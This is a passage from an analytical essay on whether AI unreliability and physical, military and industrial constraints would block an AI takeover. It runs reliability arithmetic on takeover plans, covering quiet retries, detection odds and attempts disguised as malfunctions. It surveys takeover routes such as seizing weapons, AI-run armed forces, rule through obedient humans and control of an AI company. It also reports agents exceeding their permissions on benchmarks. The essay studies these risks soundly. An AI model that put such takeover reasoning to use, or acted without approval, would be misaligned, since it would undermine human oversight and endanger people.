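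*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score on the easy questions, 92.4%. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which may not matter much in an attack on computer networks. Messier work is harder. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did best on ShellBench, a set of everyday office jobs, but finished only 62.5% of them, and that 15.7% of all the models' attempts failed at least one safety check.

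Witkin thinks AI will probably remain unreliable, though he says nobody can argue this with real confidence. One reason he gives is that it is difficult to train AI on work that is hard to check. Another is that businesses keep changing, so expensive training goes out of date.

But reliability improves with training where someone can check the result. Microsoft's *ThinkingBox* (2026) describes a hotel booking that an agent must not change without a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, changed it anyway in 15 of 20 attempts. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, it left the booking alone all 20 times. The number of tasks it passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107 out of 507, which is still only about a fifth. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the website for Rabanser and colleagues' results, treats the progress on calibration and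 safety as a sign that deliberate effort works, and suggests that developers have not yet aimed for consistency.

### The arithmetic of a long plan

Suppose a plan has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p. The whole plan then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 500-step plan succeeds 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of the time, or about 0.7%. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 61% of the time.

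Checking makes a long plan much more likely to succeed. If each step is 99% reliable and a checker catches and repairs 95% of the errors, only 0.05% of steps still go wrong, and a 500-step plan succeeds about 78% of the time (0.9995⁵⁰⁰).

| Success per step | 50 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99%, with 95% of errors repaired | 98% | 78% | 8% |
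| 99.9%, with 95% of errors repaired | 99.8% | 98% | 78% |

Making a plan ten times as long lowers its chance of success almost as much as making errors ten times as common. Witkin says a takeover would take thousands or even millions of precise, high-stakes actions. To have an even chance of completing a million steps without an error, an AI could have an error rate of only about one in 1.4 million. If it got 99% of steps right before checking, the checker could miss only about one error in 14,000. If Witkin is right about the number of steps, and each of them is essential, unreliability is a very strong barrier.

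Nobody knows the right numbers, because a step could be one email or a week spent breaking into a network, and no one has measured success per step on anything like a takeover. High reliability also takes many attempts to establish. A model with an 86% chance of success on each attempt would pass 20 in a row about 5% of the time, so passing all 20 of Microsoft's attempts does not show that a model has reached 99%. Showing with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time takes about 300 attempts without a failure, and showing that it succeeds at least 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000.

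METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the length of tasks that models complete 50% and 80% of the time, which gives another way to estimate the difficulty. Suppose a model has the same chance of failing in every hour of work. If it succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Its chance of completing a 2,000-hour plan would be practically zero. This estimate is pessimistic about the AI's chances, because an agent working for a year could use outside checks that a test does not provide.

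A reader of Witkin's essay points out that people are unreliable too, and that software companies manage this by adding people who test and review each other's work. The reader thinks AI models could fill those roles. That is plausible for software, where running the program exposes many errors, but there is no such test for a plan to deceive a government.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The model assumes that a repaired error has no lasting effect, but an agent may delete the only copy of a file or send a message that it cannot take back. Suppose that one error in ten does permanent damage before the checker acts. The chance of completing 500 steps at the 99% level then falls from 78% to 48%. The result is the same if one error in ten alerts people who then stop the plan. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic,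 and recommends measuring how well a system can recover from them. We can't predict from an average error rate alone which kind of failure a plan would run into.

Errors may also be correlated. A second checker that independently catches 95% of what the first one misses would raise the success rate from 78% to about 99%. If the second checker is a copy of the first and misses the same errors, the rate stays at 78%.

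Correlated errors can also make a plan more likely to succeed. Suppose a system makes no errors on half of the possible plans and errs on 2% of steps on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but a plan chosen at random now succeeds about half the time, compared with 0.7% when the errors are evenly spread. If the system could tell in advance which plans it would fail at, it could avoid them and almost always succeed. Rabanser and colleagues' GAIA results are mildly reassuring here, because the models weren't getting better at telling their successes from their failures.

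Error rates can also change during a plan. In one benchmark that Witkin cites, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of tasks with 8,000 tokens of material to handle but only 14.7% with 256,000. That result is from February 2026 and may not hold for newer models, but a long plan could easily produce more material than an agent handles well.

Some plans can succeed even if some of their steps fail. If an attacker tries to break into 500 computers and each attempt independently has an 85% chance of working, the attacker will get into at least 400 of them more than 99% of the time. A plan that needs only 400 will therefore almost always succeed, while one that needs all 500 will almost always fail.

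### One fragile plan or many cheap tries

The same model can look reliable or unreliable depending on how success is counted. Skorburg gives the example of a model with an 80% chance of completing a task. In four attempts, it succeeds at least once 99.8% of the time but succeeds all four times only 41% of the time. The 41% figure matters more to an accountant, while the 99.8% figure matters more to a burglar who can try four windows unnoticed.

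Whether unreliability prevents a takeover therefore depends on which of these a takeover attempt resembles. It also depends on what people do after a failed try. Take the 500-step plan that succeeds 0.7% of the time, and suppose AI systems can keep starting it again until they succeed or people put a stop to the whole effort. If s is the chance that a try succeeds and d is the chance that a failed try leads people to end the effort, the chance of eventual success is

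s / (s + (1 − s)d).

| Chance that a failed try ends the effort | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 1% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 87% |

The AI is equally unreliable in every row, so all of the difference comes from people's response.

Breaking into computers is the best example of a task at which an attacker can fail repeatedly with little consequence, since attackers probe networks constantly and most failures attract no attention. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in a September essay that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. An attack like that could succeed even if any particular break-in failed. Overthrowing a government is different, because the attempt is public and the government will respond before there is a second one.

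A real attempt would probably include both steps that can be retried and steps that cannot. If the AI systems can quietly retry 450 of the 500 steps until they work, only the other 50 have to succeed the first time. At a 99% success rate per step, that raises the plan's chance of success from 0.7% to 61%. Whether unreliability would stop the plan therefore depends much more on the number of steps that cannot be repeated than on the plan's total length.

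The evidence on how people would respond is mixed. Governments can act quickly. Witkin describes how the Trump administration suspended foreign access to Claude Fable 5, which in practice cut off everyone. But Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated the main model involved but later released stronger ones. People may also fail to recognise a takeover attempt. If about one in seven ordinary runs fails a safety check, as on ShellBench, a deliberate attempt could look like another malfunction.

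### Why an unreliable system might still try

An unreliable system might attempt a takeover despite a poor chance of success, because it may also be unreliable at judging its chances. In the earlier example based on Carlsmith's scheme, a system with no inhibitions attempts a takeover if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. If it believes the chance is 70% when it is really 1%, it will try and almost certainly fail. A system that expects to be retrained might try even if it correctly judges its chance to be poor.

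Inconsistency makes any drastic action an agent attempts likely to fail, but good behaviour can be inconsistent too, which makes it hard to guarantee that there will be no attempts. If only one run in a million led an agent to attempt something drastic, a company that starts ten million runs a day would have about ten attempts a day. Most would fail, and the company could learn from them if it noticed them.

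A failed takeover attempt could still kill people. An AI that tried to seize a power grid and lost control of it might black out hospitals for weeks. Ordinary AI mistakes can be dangerous even when no AI is seeking power. In September 2026, CNN reported that an AI-assisted intelligence report had falsely described a Chinese ship as carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. According to Johnstone (2026), *The Real Danger Of AI*, American military planes were already in the air to attack the ship when human intelligence exposed the error. One source told CNN that it "almost started a war".

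Skorburg thinks AI-assisted cyberattacks or unreliable agents in weapons and infrastructure are likely to cause a recoverable catastrophe of this general kind. He borrows the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover, and accumulative risks, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society. He argues that unreliability protects against decisive risks but adds to accumulative ones.

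People could also lose control gradually, without any AI planning it, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Unreliability would slow that process, because an AI that needs constant checking is a less attractive replacement for a person. But the process doesn't depend on a long chain of steps all going right, and employers could still replace a person with an AI that makes mistakes if it were cheap enough.

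## Whether physical force and industry are the real obstacle

Even if an AI system could carry out a year-long plan without a mistake, armed people could resist it, and it would depend on machines that people build, power and repair. Many sceptics think this is the real obstacle to a takeover. They can accept that AI will outdo people at planning, deception and research and still doubt a takeover, because those abilities don't give a system tanks, power stations or anyone's obedience. On this view, AI systems mainly lack resources and access, and every route to takeover requires some that they can't get.

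### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to change the world around it. Solving a Millennium Prize problem, for example, would not give a system authority over a power station. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stop very capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. Many people who fear superintelligence doubt this, so they concentrate on ensuring that a powerful system would have good goals.

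Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is that people have usually taken decades to reorganise their work around a new technology. Almost 40 years passed between Thomas Edison's first power station and clear gains in productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. People can also adopt a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Learning is also slow where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could not let them learn by crashing.

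This evidence is strongest for work where a regulator or a cautious manager can say no. It is weaker for software, because less than two years after the essay came out, AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, have since restated the view for a world with much better AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They criticise the assumption that superintelligence will remove every such bottleneck, and point out that both the AI industry's chief executives and some of its fiercest critics hold it.

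Kapoor and colleagues also criticize people who identify a bottleneck without asking how to remove it. If someone said that AI will speed up drug discovery but not clinical trials, which take years, they would ask how to make the trials faster. That is sensible advice for medicine, but it weakens the case for relying on bottlenecks as protection. People who work to remove the bottlenecks that delay AI's benefits may also remove some that delay its dangers. For example, an army might reform its purchasing rules to get better drones sooner.

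### Three separate requirements

Physical power covers at least three requirements, and a sceptic can be right about one of them and wrong about another.

- Defeating resistance means beating armed forces, deterring them, or getting them not to fight.
- Holding control means preventing people from regrouping later and shutting the AI systems down.
- Keeping industry running without willing workers means that chips, electricity and factories remain available even if people refuse to help or are dead.

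Every takeover needs the first two requirements in some form, but it needs the third only if people stop working. A common mistake in arguments about physical power is to conclude that AI systems can't take over because they can't meet the third requirement.

### Defeating armed resistance

Steckler argues that AI systems could overcome armed forces only through some combination of three approaches. Each has its own main obstacle.

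| Approach | What it would involve | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Take over existing weapons | Seizing or disabling what armed forces already have | People operate and guard most of it, and keep it off the internet |
| Build new weapons | Using automated factories, or persuading people to do the work | Construction takes years, and people might notice |
| Make armed forces stand down | Threatening or persuading leaders, or controlling something too dangerous to fight over | Leaders have to give in, and their subordinates have to obey |

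Steckler's best evidence concerns the first approach. The US military has over 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, in some 80 countries and territories. It has thousands of combat aircraft, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. As one of hundreds of company commanders, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of equipment, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with complete control of the internet and the power grid.

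In the usual takeover story, the armed forces have already built autonomous weapons and handed control of them to AI. Steckler cites a LessWrong post, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, as a summary of such stories. He replies that pilots still operate most "AI-enabled" drones. These drones use narrow AI instead of the most advanced general models, and they can't take off by themselves. Someone has to switch on a small drone by hand, and a crew has to load a large one onto a catapult.

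Humanoid robots are further behind. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) describes a video in which a robot made by the company Foundation gingerly loads a mortar. The company's founder hopes to build autonomous weapons, but this demonstration is far short of a working robot army.

Steckler also doubts that armed forces could change quickly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. RUSI's *How the UK will fight wars in the age of ‘killer robots’* (2026) quotes the researcher Noah Sylvia, who says that some essential British military programs are decades old, hard to update, and unable to connect to each other. The Ministry of Defence has to fix this before it can add AI.

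The cavalry example also shows how fast an army can change once it is losing. During the Second World War, American factories built about 300,000 military aircraft in roughly five years. A government's peacetime habits are therefore a poor guide to what it would do if a rival's AI-run forces were winning.

Even so, Steckler's figures are strong evidence that AI systems couldn't seize the American arsenal by hacking today, or for some years yet. We can infer much less from them about what happens if the crews stay in place and act on information from AI. AI can affect where people point weapons it doesn't control. The American planes that nearly attacked a Chinese ship over a false AI-assisted report had human crews and hadn't been hacked.

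The second approach, building new weapons, is slow. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. AI might greatly shorten the design work, but if half of the F-35's fifteen years went on design and paperwork that AI could finish almost at once, seven and a half years would still remain. Cheap drones take far less time than a fighter, so these examples don't set a firm lower limit. Steckler argues more generally that the delay would give people time to become more alert to the risks from AI.

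The third approach doesn't involve touching any equipment, so the $400 million figure doesn't apply. It depends on obedience, and soldiers might refuse an order to surrender to a machine, as troops in Moscow refused their orders in 1991. But fear has held back well-armed states before. Steckler mentions that an AI system could gain control of something like America's nuclear arsenal, which would make resistance seem too dangerous.

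Old and isolated nuclear systems are a good defence against that, but governments could remove this defence by adding AI to these systems. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) names the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications as the most serious long-term risk of military AI.

Steckler admits that none of these obstacles is insurmountable by itself, but argues that AI systems are unlikely to overcome all the necessary ones. That is a reasonable argument about any one approach, but the obstacles aren't independent. A government that put AI in charge of its forces would remove several of them at once.

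### Moving materials around the world

Shahin Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science-fiction writer, thinks that predictions of extinction neglect the physical side, though he has always assumed that machines could become better than the best people. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, he complains that these predictions contain tens of thousands of words about computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs about the killing.

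Kaveh mainly criticises *AI 2027*. In one of its endings, a superintelligent system kills everyone by 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Kaveh objects that the materials for a machine civilisation take a long time to haul around the world. He also thinks nobody could prepare a synchronised global attack in secret, because the logistics would be impossible. In his view, *AI 2027* takes its idea of how hacking works and applies it to the physical world.

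He particularly dislikes comparisons with chess. We can predict that a much stronger player will win, without predicting any of her moves, because both players start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who starts without her queen will usually lose to a strong club player. People often make the same prediction about superintelligence, but in a conflict with AI, humans would start with nearly all the mines, ports, power stations and armies. This advantage is good support for Kaveh's position for as long as humans keep it.

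His argument is stronger against extinction than against takeover. A system that planned to kill everyone by 2030 would need machines that could replace human workers by then, but one that aimed only for control could keep using the existing workers and supply chains and would have to transport much less material.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that he also expected physical bodies and infrastructure to become the main limit on AI's influence once AI systems in data centres match people. He thinks a rapid transformation of the economy would then remove that limit.

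The two men therefore disagree about how fast factories and robots can multiply. Growing from one million capable robots to one billion takes about ten doublings, which would take ten years if the number doubles every year and two and a half years if it doubles every three months. Nobody has run an industry that builds itself, so we don't know which figure is closer. The slowest input would limit the growth rate, and that might be copper or permits to build a port.

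### Whether AI could outlast human industry

Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, argues more simply that people can unplug the AI. Today's systems need people to provide electricity, hardware and maintenance around the clock. Gyges would start to worry about an AI that could get its own power, parts and warehouse with fences and armed guards, but thinks we are nowhere close to building one.

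No current AI could survive if everyone stopped looking after its machines. But before people unplug a system, they have to know something is wrong, agree on what to do, and be able to manage without it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept going for days. If an AI system runs inside a large company, the company's warehouse, fence and guards already protect it, as they protect anything else running there.

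Steven Byrnes and a reader of *Foom & Doom* argued about a more extreme case, in which human industry stops. The reader assumed that a misaligned superintelligence existed, but expected its robots and chips to fail within weeks or months without modern civilisation to support them. Technology that removed the need for long supply chains would take at least a year of real-world experiments. The reader thought that if AI systems had not automated the economy first, they would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots.

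Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving a single AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip, attached to a solar panel, and controls two robots. The robots can start another copy of the AI whenever they salvage another chip and panel, and they can build more robots from scrap. Solar cells last about 30 years and good chips can last for decades, so Byrnes thought the AI would have plenty of time to work out how to make new ones. It could also use a much simpler and slower method of making chips than any business would pay for.

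The reader answered that the power grid would collapse within days, leaving the AI without electricity in two weeks at most. Byrnes pointed out that he had included the solar panel for this reason. The reader, who had missed that, then agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though "painfully and slowly".

Byrnes and the reader ended up closer to agreement than they began, but a lot depends on Byrnes's assumption of a new kind of AI that is as capable as a great scientist and fits on a single chip. The reader expected the first dangerous systems to need far more computing power, and a system that needs a data centre can't run on one rooftop solar panel.

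The robots also have to replace themselves faster than they break. Suppose each robot takes 18 months to build another. If a robot lasts two years, it builds 24/18 = 1.33 others, so the population grows by a third each generation. If it lasts only one year, it builds 0.67, and the population shrinks. A thousand such robots and their descendants would build only about 2,000 more before the last one broke. Small differences in durability or skill could therefore decide whether the AI survives. Today's robots, which depend on parts from all over the world, surely couldn't replace themselves fast enough.

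The reader thought this mattered even if AI could eventually solve the problem. People have longer to notice and respond if AI systems have to automate much of the economy before they can do without humans. Similarly, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI that had taken over one country would need to build robots that could run industry, and would be most vulnerable to attack from other countries while building them.

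### People as the workforce

An AI system that leaves people alive can let them do the physical work. Live Science's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* presents the writer Gregory Stock's view that people would be so useful to a future AI that it would not need to get rid of them.

Human workers could keep industry running for an AI without supporting it. Staff at a power station usually go on working after a coup because their own families need the electricity, and many would probably do the same after an AI takeover. They could also strike or sabotage the equipment, so the AI would need some way to deter them. Deterring them is part of holding control, which is a different problem from building a robot workforce.

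In the same exchange, Byrnes asked why an AI couldn't gain power as Joseph Stalin did, since Stalin's intelligence was not superhuman. The reader gave several reasons why Stalin had an easier task. He was willing to wait a long time, and he already had considerable power as General Secretary of the Communist Party. He made alliances and broke them when it suited him. He also inherited a working state, so he didn't have to create a civilisation out of almost nothing. But the reader expected a successful AI takeover to happen in much the same way as Stalin's rise. The reader added that most successful coups are won by convincing everyone that everyone else will obey the group taking power, rather than by fighting.

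I find this the most serious problem for the view that AI's lack of weapons would stop it.

A ruler relies far more on other people's weapons than on his own. But Stalin had advantages that an AI system might lack, since his police feared him and nobody could switch him off. An AI system would need people or machines to punish disobedience for it. Until it had them, governments could freeze its money and blockade any territory it held.

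An AI would also have to control far more than one country. The post on robotic infrastructure suggests that it would probably rule through human figureheads and need different methods for different systems of government. A secret adviser might be enough in a dictatorship, while a democracy would need a puppet who could win office. Such plans are hard to synchronise, and an AI that took one country first would give rival AI systems time to take others. Controlling all of humanity therefore looks much harder than ruling one country as Stalin did.

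### Governments and armies may hand over control

In *Could a company overpower nations*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra explains why governments might voluntarily give AI systems the means of force. She thinks people will need AI to protect them from other AI, just as police officers need cars because criminals have them. Developers already rely on AI to fix software flaws as fast as AI can find them. If drones could hunt people down anywhere, police forces might need drones of their own.

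Cotra expects every country's armed forces to eventually depend entirely on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run forces. Developers will probably train these systems in broadly similar ways, so a flaw that leads one to undermine human control could easily affect the others. The AI systems running the American and Chinese armed forces might then cooperate against both governments, even if the systems had different goals.

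If this happened, Steckler's first obstacle would be gone, because the armed forces would have replaced the crewed, offline equipment themselves. He thinks it is misguided to assume that geopolitical pressure would suddenly make the US military irreversibly reliant on AI, and he is probably right about the next few years. Cotra gives no date for complete dependence, so the two may disagree more about timing than about what could happen.

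People could also leave much of the judgement to AI while formally staying in charge. The Global Challenges Foundation warns that the military AI race leaves less time for human decisions, and that commanders may rely on an AI recommendation instead of waiting for a detailed analysis. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine that is usually helpful. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, says the US is already integrating AI into military logistics and intelligence. She thinks it would help to train commanders to assess the systems' responses critically.

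Influencing recommendations would give an AI much less control than commanding forces would. A crew might bomb the wrong ship because of a bad report, but they would probably ask questions if someone told them to bomb their own capital.

### Control of an AI company first

AI systems might gain control of an AI company before they had any physical force, while the company kept paying for their electricity. In Cotra's scenario of a takeover from inside an AI company, the agents seize physical power only at the end, once governments and armed forces depend on the company's systems.

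The company's position could become very strong if AI speeds up AI research. Cotra says the leading companies have recently been within a few months of each other. If progress became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace. The leader's AI might then be so far ahead that nobody else's could defend against it, and the police and armed forces would have to rely on that one company. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop advanced weapons.

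One of Cotra's main worries is that a chief executive could secretly train AI to be loyal to him. That would be a human seizure of power, but AI systems that controlled the company could exploit the same position. She is interested in two rules that would make this harder. Companies would have to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally, and they would have to train models to obey the law instead of the company. Someone outside the company would have to check that it follows both rules.

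The AI systems might not have to be brilliant either. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and have more resources. This is an answer to the claim that intelligence doesn't bring power, since he thinks the power would come largely from numbers. But people would have to build the computers for all those systems and put them to work, so his scenario also depends on people handing over a large part of the economy.

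### Blocking takeover or delaying it

The physical obstacle has very different effects on different routes. These are rough judgements.

| Route | Who supplies the force | Who runs industry | Effect of the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems fight with weapons they have seized or built | AI systems | People or robots | Blocks the route today, and probably for years |
| AI systems kill nearly everyone and carry on alone | AI systems | Robots | Blocks the route until robots can maintain industry |
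| Governments come to depend on AI-run forces | Governments, at first | Paid workers | Delays the route until governments hand over control |
| AI systems rule through people who obey them | Soldiers and police | Paid workers | Has little direct effect |

To show that the obstacle blocks every route, a sceptic has to address the routes in the last two rows. These depend on what governments, soldiers and workers would agree to do, so facts about helicopters and shipping are not enough. Steckler's evidence about military bureaucracy is the kind needed for the third row. For the fourth, a sceptic would need reasons to think enough people would refuse to obey, or would find out in time what they were obeying.

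Someone who thinks takeover is likely has to explain who would supply the force and why those people would keep supplying it once they understood the situation, not just say that a superintelligence would find a way. Carlsmith observes in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* that classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and in many ways. If physical obstacles make that assumption false, a system has more to lose by trying, even if some route to takeover remains open.

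The obstacle also matters more for short forecasts than for long ones. Armed forces will not rebuild themselves around AI within a year, so anyone who shares Paul Christiano's estimate of roughly a 10% risk of takeover in that time has to assume that an AI could avoid most of the physical work or do it extremely fast. Steckler's examples are much less reassuring over fifteen years.

The value of a delay depends on what people do during it. Suppose that each year people have a 10% chance of permanently closing a route to takeover and a 5% chance of handing over enough control to open it. The route then has about a 27% chance of opening within ten years. If the two yearly chances are swapped, that rises to about 54%. The physical obstacle is the same in both cases, and it delays a takeover only until people decide either to secure their weapons and industry or to hand over control of them.
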